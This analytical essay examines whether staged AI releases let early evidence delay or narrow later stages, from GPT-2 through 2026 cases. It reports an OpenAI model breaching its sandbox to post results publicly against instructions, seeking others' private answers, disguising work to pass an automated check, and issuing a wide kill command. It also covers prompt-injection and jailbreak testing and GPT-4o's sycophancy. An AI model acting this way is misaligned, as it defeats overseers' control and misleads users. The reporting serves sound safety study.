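OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, the company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a much smaller version and wrote of the full one, "we are not releasing the trained model."

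OpenAI's February post did not mention releasing the rest of GPT-2 in steps. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" only in its May update, which MIT Technology Review described as OpenAI revising its stance on withholding the model. So for the first three months, OpenAI had announced no later stage that evidence could have stopped.

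### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI released the four sizes at intervals of about three months. Size here means the number of parameters, another name for the weights.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
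| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on social impacts, model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Stronger detector, updated report |

Early accounts give the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, the figures OpenAI first used. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) is the source for the November date.

In May, OpenAI listed factors it had considered before releasing the second size, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish a similar model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI judged the new model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train one as good. It didn't say how much weight each factor carried, but promised to share "our heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month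 mark.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) did not turn these factors into a rule in their August report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and that the field urgently needed principled frameworks for doing so.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest models privately with outside researchers, eventually at four partner institutions. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods could detect its output. Partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and had to show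 the company any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story about a seized North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. They picked the most readable results and showed them to people recruited online. Readers found the 355-million model's text credible about 66 per cent of the time, and the two larger models' text about 75 per cent of the time. In one group, 72 per cent of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real Times articles. In the August post that released the 774-million model, OpenAI wrote that such research made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

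In October, Kreps and McCain reported a second study that was closer to automated propaganda because nobody picked out the best stories. For each of the three larger models, they generated 300 stories and had 200 people each rate one for how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full 1.5-billion model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said the results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model".

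The study was too small to show much about that difference. Assuming a standard deviation of about 2 points in individual scores, a study with 200 readers per model could reliably detect only gaps of about half a point or more. Detecting a gap of 0.19 would take roughly 1,700 readers per model. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. They also noted that the full model's best stories did better, with 19 of 200 readers giving it perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

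The choice of comparison also matters. OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million-parameter model, which it had already released. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million-parameter model, a significant difference. If a developer always compares the next model with the last one it released, every step can look small even when the total change is large. OpenAI could fairly reply that the last public model is the right baseline, because anyone who wants to misuse GPT-2 already has it. But with that baseline, releasing one size makes the next easier to justify, whatever the researchers find about the full model's risk.

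The published version of this research, by Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), discloses that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked there. Kreps paid for the research with her own research funds. Its *Appendix* (2020) dates the survey of the 774-million model to 9 September in the text, after the model's release, but to 10 August in the table, before the release. The table is probably right, since OpenAI was already citing results for that model in August.

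Middlebury's researchers studied deliberate misuse by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2 on writings by far-right mass shooters, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources and wrote propaganda that mostly kept to the same ideology. The researchers then tested a detector built with GROVER, a fake-news model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The detector was much worse at recognising text from the fine-tuned copies than text from ordinary GPT-2, though the sample was small. However, it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of a network's posts, experts would have good reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

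OpenAI's own work on detection had mixed results. In May, its simple detector identified unrestricted text from the smallest model 88 per cent of the time and from the largest 74 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In August, OpenAI wrote that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. By November, a stronger detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time.

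Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and GPT-2 wrote one in 100 of them. A detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of post would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one flag in 11 would be wrong. OpenAI agreed that its detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone and said platforms should combine it with human judgement and account data.

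OpenAI said that publishing the full weights would help researchers build detectors. Some evidence supports this, since detectors trained on the smaller models' text did worse on text from the larger models. But OpenAI had already published about 250,000 samples from each model size in May, so researchers could study ordinary output without the weights, though they needed the weights to study fine-tuned versions.

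Finally, OpenAI staff looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They saw people discussing misuse but found no direct misuse and only a few explicit public plans for it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

This was reassuring about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are harder to observe and that OpenAI couldn't devote significant resources to them. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Because the weights were public, OpenAI had no logs to check. Its monitoring was therefore most likely to miss the most capable users.

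### Copies made elsewhere

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild GPT-2. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. None had yet published a full-size model, and some developers were holding back their own versions. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and GROVER's developers withheld its largest versions for a time.

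Connor Leahy, a computer science student at the Technical University of Munich, came close to publishing a full-size copy of GPT-2 in June 2019. He trained it on computers that Google lent him for free and spent 600 to 800 euros of his own. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) said he would release it on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He then talked to people who disagreed, including some at OpenAI, and cancelled the release.

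Leahy's *Addendum* reports that his model was far weaker than GPT-2. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where lower scores are better, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. He thought it might be less dangerous than OpenAI's smallest model, and said the result didn't affect his main reasons for holding back. Leahy had announced a release date and said what would change it. He then changed it because arguments persuaded him, so this was not a case of an early release producing evidence that stopped a later one.

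Later in August, a team at Brown University published the weights of its own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had reproduced many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 of cloud computing. On most tests their model performed about as well as OpenAI's. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters.

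OpenAI therefore released its full model when close equivalents were already available. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its original plan to provide "a test case of a full staged release process" for future developers. It could have published the model as soon as the copies appeared, so perhaps it waited for its partners' results to show others how to run a staged release properly. That reason would have applied whatever the partners found.

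### Whether any finding could have stopped it

As far as the public record shows, no finding from an early stage changed the date or size of a later GPT-2 release. OpenAI released the full model in November, roughly on the schedule it had given in August. The most visible change of plan came in May, when OpenAI moved from withholding the model to releasing it in steps, which gave people more access.

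The GPT-2 release meets two of the four conditions. OpenAI had announced a later stage by August at the latest, and earlier stages produced some evidence, since partners had private access to the largest models and OpenAI watched how people used the public ones. The later stage didn't change, so there was no change for that evidence to cause. OpenAI did delay the full model by nine months, but it chose to do so in February because of its own worries, before anyone outside had used the model.

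By November one of the partners whose findings OpenAI had said might change its plans had shown that people could turn GPT-2 into a propaganda writer. But OpenAI had set no threshold for such findings. It might have chosen any of the following rules, and the evidence would have led to different decisions:

- Wait if readers find the full model significantly more credible than the 774-million one. The Cornell result would have allowed the release.
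- Wait if researchers can fine-tune GPT-2 to write consistent extremist propaganda. The Middlebury result would have stopped it.
- Wait until a detector is 99.9 per cent accurate. OpenAI's own detector would have stopped it, perhaps for good.

The last two rules would have been poor ones in November 2019. Brown's model was public, so anyone who wanted to make propaganda could have fine-tuned that instead, and withholding OpenAI's version would have protected few people. This was a good reason to go ahead with the release, but it makes GPT-2 a weak test of whether evidence can halt one.

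The delay may have achieved something else. In February OpenAI had hoped only to limit who could copy the model at first and to give the field more time to discuss the problem. Other developers did adopt similar caution for a while, and the partners' studies might not have happened without the delay. But the extra time was short. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. He was commenting on a retrospective by Jack Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic and who compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

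### Two hosted previews

OpenAI's next two large previews were of hosted models. When it opened GPT-3 to approved customers in June 2020, it said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns. In a March 2022 review of what it had learned, OpenAI said it had at first worried most about political disinformation. The misuse it caught was more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. That supports the claim that previews reveal things their developers didn't expect.

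Outside researchers also tested GPT-3 while the waiting list was in place. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* that there was "a real prospect" of automated tools writing content for disinformation campaigns. It recommended concentrating on the fake accounts that spread such text, because identifying the author of each message would be very hard. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, it credited its progress on safety, including a content filter and models that followed instructions better, and kept its rules against harmful uses.

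OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, to a few hundred people in April 2022. It barred commercial use and sexual, violent and political images, and asked early users not to share realistic faces. It also blocked uploads of pictures of real people because of the risk of deepfakes. In May it reported that users had made more than three million images. Its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week.

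Access grew quickly after that. In July OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waiting list and allowed commercial use. In September it let users upload and edit faces, saying it had improved its filters, and then removed the waiting list. It kept the bans on sexual and violent images and on likenesses of public figures.

Neither preview meets the condition that a later stage changed. OpenAI had announced no date for opening either system to everyone, so outsiders can't tell whether anything it learned delayed the opening. Some limits did last longer than others, and OpenAI said it lifted the ban on faces because its safeguards had improved. Competition may also have been a reason, since Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion a month earlier, without OpenAI's restrictions.

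### Why the record suits both sides

In all three cases OpenAI collected evidence from early users, published at least some of it, and then gave more people access. A defender can point out that little serious misuse came to light and that OpenAI added safeguards as it went, so the evidence was mostly good and OpenAI acted on it. A critic can point out that when the evidence was bad, as with Middlebury's propaganda findings or the weak detector, OpenAI found a reason to continue. Without a stopping rule, neither can show that OpenAI kept or broke a promise.

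OpenAI gave GPT-2's weights away, so it had little to lose in sales by waiting, though it may have cared about its reputation and its standing with researchers. It sold access to GPT-3 and, from July 2022, to DALL-E 2. Access widened in all three cases, which counts against the idea that only revenue drives a release forward. But GPT-2's release isn't evidence that OpenAI would hold back a product that customers were waiting to pay for. The GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 previews could have provided that evidence, but OpenAI didn't publicly report a fault in either that was serious enough to test its willingness to wait.

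## Early stages that delayed or narrowed the next one

The previews of GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 grew until anyone could sign up, but in at least five cases between 2024 and 2026, a developer paused a stage, held back the next one or opened it in a reduced form. These are the closest examples on record of staged release working as intended, though in most of them the early stage contributed less to the change than it first appears.

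### A pause inside OpenAI

OpenAI's long-running model is the clearest of the five cases. OpenAI paused it after staff use exposed faults that the company's tests had missed. About two months before its July 2026 account, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

OpenAI described two incidents. In one, it had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the task's public rules called for posting them on a code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. In the other, the model tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem it had been set. It also disguised part of its work to get past an automated check, and said openly in its comments that it was doing so.

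OpenAI quickly took down the public post, but others in the contest had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. A stage limited to a company's own staff can therefore have outside effects that the company can't reverse.

OpenAI took back access that staff already had. By its account, they would otherwise have kept that access, and the incidents caused the pause. The case therefore meets the conditions on evidence, change and cause, but not the condition that outsiders can see the plan beforehand. The public learned of the pause only after it was over, and OpenAI did not give its dates or length, saying only that access had resumed several weeks before 20 July.

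OpenAI reported no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since then. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards strict and was adjusting them to interrupt staff less often. One of the actions that the safeguards missed in OpenAI's replay before restoring access was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI classed it as low-severity without explaining its severity scale, so outsiders can't judge how strict a standard the model had to meet.

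OpenAI also lost no customers by pausing. The pause is good evidence that the company will interrupt its own work when a model misbehaves, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a product people were paying for.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff got access on 24 February. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

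Six weeks later Anthropic announced that it did not plan to sell the model generally. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), offered them up to $100 million in free use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

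Simon Willison, an independent developer, found the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details.

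Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it wrote in the system card that the restriction did not stem from its safety policy. The decision is more impressive as an act of caution because no rule required it, but it is a poor guide to the next model because Anthropic had not said beforehand what level of hacking ability would keep a model off general sale.

Another possible motive for a small launch is a shortage of computing power. In late April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, citing both security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Yet when Anthropic launched a Mythos-class model for everyone in June,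 it planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. The spokesperson's statement could still be true, because serving a few dozen partners takes far less computing power than serving every subscriber. But capacity would have been a problem for a general release in April too.

The government's objection may have delayed the wider preview by about a month, but it did not make the preview smaller. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The partners' findings did not cause the delay.

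### How the preview shaped Fable 5

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to all users once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and that it would try those safeguards first on a weaker model. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4.7 with filters that blocked high-risk hacking requests, and wrote that what it learned from their use would help it work towards a broad release of the stronger models.

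Anthropic ran two early stages at once. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and Opus 4.7 tested the filters on ordinary customers. The division made sense because vetted defenders have little reason to attack a filter. But Opus 4.7 was a weaker model, and Anthropic expected criminals to try harder to get past the filters of a Mythos-class model because the reward was greater. An absence of serious attacks on Opus 4.7 would therefore have been only modest reassurance.

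The company's public statements about the safeguards changed quickly:

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's position on safeguards for Mythos-class models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | It needs to make progress and will start with an Opus model |
| 22 May | No company, including Anthropic, has strong enough safeguards |
| 28 May | It has made "swift progress" and plans a wide release within weeks |
| 2 June | It has yet to develop the highly robust safeguards it needs |
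| 9 June | The safeguards are "now robust enough for a general release" |

The May statements come from the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The 2 June statement, made a week before the launch, is in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic's design choices suggest that it could launch in June because it accepted imprecise safeguards, though a critic will conclude that it chose the date in May and declared the safeguards ready on time. On 2 June it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and a week later it launched with strong but imprecise ones. The general version, Claude Fable 5, passed any request that its filters flagged as hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that this would catch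 harmless requests, and wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It estimated that the filters would affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Most of Anthropic's evidence that the filters worked came from deliberate attacks on them. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic did not say how many hours without a universal jailbreak, or what other result, would have been enough.

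If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three per 1,000 hours. A hundred attackers as skilled as the testers, each working ten hours a week, would put in 1,000 hours every week, so the result is consistent with up to three new universal jailbreaks a week. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing them all was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Soon after the launch, according to PBS, the government responded to a reported way past Fable 5's safeguards by imposing the restrictions that took the model offline.

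The Glasswing partners' findings seem to have had little effect on the release date. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but people were fixing them much more slowly than the model found them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of those had been patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier also drew attention to how few flaws had been fixed, though Anthropic pointed out that most were still within the usual 90 days allowed for repairs.

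If the preview was meant to let defenders get ahead of attackers, slow patching was a reason to wait. Anthropic could answer that Fable's filters kept the public from using its hacking abilities, so the unpatched flaws mattered less. Anthropic had also warned that other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, so if it had waited for everyone to patch, attackers could have had such models by then anyway.

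The Mythos case meets two of the four conditions well. The change was real, since ordinary customers waited nine weeks after the April announcement and then got a narrower model, and Anthropic credibly attributes it to the hacking ability it had found. The condition that a later stage was planned has to be inferred from Anthropic's usual practice. Anthropic had announced no launch for Mythos Preview, but it had never before published a system card for a model without putting that model on general sale.

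Some of the evidence came from an early stage, if Anthropic's testing during internal use counts as one. But Anthropic routinely tests new models for hacking ability, and those tests would almost certainly have revealed that ability without a staff trial or partners. Staff use revealed other problems, including rare cases in which the model did things it clearly wasn't allowed to do, but Anthropic gave hacking as the main reason for the restriction.

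For the riskiest abilities, the narrow stage has become permanent. In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a verification programme with three levels of access. Vetting still applied to the version released in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra's hacking features may also prove permanent.

### Deep research and a retracted explanation

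OpenAI's deep research tool searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI made it available in ChatGPT in February 2025 but not through the API, where customers could have run it automatically.

At first OpenAI seemed to explain keeping the deep research model out of its API as a safety decision. All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API* reports that OpenAI said it would deploy the model only in ChatGPT while "we work to reconsider our approach to persuasion". The worry was that people could use such a model to spread false information widely or tailor it to each reader. OpenAI thought the model too slow and expensive for mass campaigns but wanted to study personalised persuasion.

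OpenAI then retracted the explanation. TechCrunch reported that the company called the wording incorrect and changed the document to say that its work on persuasion was separate from its plans for the API. OpenAI's safety policy would not have required a delay either, since its *Deep research System Card* (2025) rates the model "Medium" for persuasion, below the level that blocks a release.

OpenAI released the API version on 26 June 2025, four months after the system card. Its announcement, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, presented it as a new tool for developers, with prices and ways to connect it to their own data. In April, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to other rules, such as its usage policies. The company therefore did reconsider its approach, but it changed its policy rather than publishing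 a finding that deep research was safe to open up.

Only the delay is clear here. OpenAI ran its persuasion tests before the ChatGPT release, so the results were not a lesson from an early stage, and according to its own correction they did not cause the delay. The correction also goes against critics' expectation that companies will present commercial delays as caution, since OpenAI withdrew a published explanation that made it look good.

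### Claude for Chrome and a bar without a number

Anthropic came closer to stating a condition for the next stage in its pilot of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets the model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An attacker could use this to delete the user's emails or steal their data.

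In August 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and kept a waiting list for others. Its announcement included results from 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. When the model acted without asking for permission, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent succeeded with them. On a smaller set of attacks that exploit features of browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

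Anthropic wrote that it wanted to bring these rates much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely. That tied the next stage to a measurable result, which OpenAI never did with GPT-2. But Anthropic did not say how close to zero the rates had to be.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1 per cent and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. The new test used an attacker that adapted its methods, so the figure isn't directly comparable with August's, though the improvement was probably large. In December Anthropic opened the extension to its other paying customers.

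Whether 1 per cent was low enough depends partly on how many people use the product. If each user met one malicious page a month, a pilot of 1,000 people would have about 112 successful attacks a month at 11.2 per cent, and a release to a million people would have 10,000 at 1 per cent. The risk to each user would fall by a factor of 11, but the number of successful attacks would rise almost ninetyfold. A standard for widening access could reasonably limit either the risk per user or the total number of attacks, and the two limits would have led to different decisions.

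Anthropic had announced that wider access would follow, so the case meets the condition that a later stage was planned. However, the published rates came from simulated attacks that Anthropic could have run without pilot users. Anthropic had given no date for widening access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 11.2 per cent rate delayed it. Three months passed between the pilot and the next stage, which fits either a wait for better results or an ordinary product schedule.

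### Voice Engine, a first stage without a second

OpenAI's Voice Engine imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. A small group of partners began testing it in late 2023, under rules against copying anyone's voice without consent. When OpenAI previewed the model in March 2024, it said that these trials and public discussion would help it decide "whether and how" to release it widely. A year later it still had not done so. OpenAI has since offered custom voices through its API, but only to eligible customers who supply a recording of the speaker giving consent. It had never promised a general release, so the trials did not stop a planned stage. The dangers it cited, such as fraud and fake recordings in an election year, were also obvious before any partner used the model. Other companies sold voice cloning throughout, so holding back cost OpenAI some business and did little to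 keep the technology from fraudsters.

### Use and ordinary testing

Only the long-running model's pause appears to have depended on people using the model, and even that is uncertain. The public posting happened while OpenAI was running the model on a public benchmark, which it might have done without giving staff access. But the benchmark run was ordinary work rather than a safety test, and OpenAI's safety tests had missed the behaviour. The other changes were based on laboratory results, worries the company already had, or reasons it did not give.

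This may reflect the kind of danger as much as the developers' sincerity. A laboratory can measure whether a model can write an attack on a browser by asking it to write one. It is much harder to predict how a model will behave over several days when it meets an obstacle nobody thought to test for. Early stages should therefore reveal more about what models do on their own than about what criminals could do with them, especially when the early users are vetted.

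Anthropic could measure known prompt injection attacks on Claude for Chrome in the laboratory, but it also wanted the pilot to reveal new ones, because people keep inventing them. Good evidence that the pilot worked as a safeguard would be an attack that a user encountered, that the 123 test cases had not covered, and that made Anthropic postpone the next group of users. The rates Anthropic published can't show whether this happened.

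## Releases withdrawn after they had reached the public

Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of launching it, because users had got it to post racist abuse. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for writing about science, three days after launch, when researchers showed that it made up facts and references.

Some of the four conditions are easier to check for a withdrawal than for a delay. A developer that puts a model on general release clearly intends to keep it available, and its removal is public. It is harder to establish where the evidence came from and whether it caused the decision, but both are well documented for two recent withdrawals. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that some of its own testers had doubts about before launch, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 because the US government ordered restrictions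 on it.

### A warning before the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update meant to make the model's personality more intuitive. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version flattered users, praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI said it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

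OpenAI explained itself twice. The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, and did not mention any warning. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and went through the checks the update had passed on its way to launch:

| Check before launch | What OpenAI looked at | The April update |
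|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good results |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus advice on subjects such as suicide | Included no test for flattery |
| Small user trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

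OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, its word for this flattery, for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI used even its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block a launch.

The fault probably began in training. OpenAI trains its models to produce responses that score well on several signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

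The user trial then judged the update partly by the same kind of approval, so it shared the bias. A bigger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. If, to use an invented figure, 55 per cent of users preferred the flattering version in a side-by-side comparison, a trial of 1,000 people would show a statistically significant preference for it about nine times in ten, and a trial of 10,000 almost every time.

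The expert testers were the only people in the process whose judgement didn't depend on what users liked. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their "subjective flags". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The New York Times gave a harsher account. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, a version known internally as "HH" won the trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was sycophantic, but management approved it.

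The two versions differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. If so, launching was an understandable misjudgement, because someone has vague doubts about most products. If the team named the fault, OpenAI launched knowing about it, which is much closer to what critics of staged release expect. OpenAI has an interest in the milder version, while the Times relied on people's memories of an episode that had since become notorious. Both versions agree that experienced staff objected and that OpenAI gave more weight to results from the user trial.

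### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

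The withdrawal meets all four conditions. OpenAI had meant to keep the update, people's use of it exposed the fault, the company removed it, and nothing else explains the removal. But the decisive evidence came from general release, the widest stage. A warning that could have spared the public the faulty update had emerged in the smaller stages, but OpenAI launched on schedule.

The rollback did OpenAI little harm because the company had the previous version ready as a substitute. Keeping the update might have done more harm, since so many people were mocking or criticising it. One critic, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted, since the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

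The March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Sam Altman and other leaders had started getting puzzling emails that month from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases concern ChatGPT in general, so they don't show how much harm was caused by an update that lasted less than a week. They do suggest that a rollback fixes only the faults introduced by the newest version.

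After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions even when user trials look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial for volunteers before some launches, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

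The promise to block launches based on testers' impressions is the most important of these because it reverses the rule OpenAI had just followed. Under the new rule, the April update should have waited. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object or how strongly, and few updates will please every tester, so the company still has to use its discretion. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI keeps the promise only if it published what testers said before each launch.

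The commercial pressure behind the April decision also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to The Decoder's summary, and OpenAI wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. It also brought back a warmer tone that users had missed. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its new rule, but the user numbers that had outweighed the testers' concerns in April still mattered a great deal to the company.

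### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, to its Project Glasswing partners. Three days later it switched both off for all users.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or take the model off the market.

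An export-control order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 pm Washington time. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and it first failed at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026). A company can therefore withdraw a hosted model worldwide in under five hours, if it is willing to leave customers with a weaker one.

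### Why Anthropic disagreed

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to look for software weaknesses, which its filters were supposed to prevent. It found several, and in one case also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weaknesses minor and already known, and objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. The statement noted that Anthropic had said at launch that some ways around the safeguards would always exist. It argued that recalling models over a single narrow workaround would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

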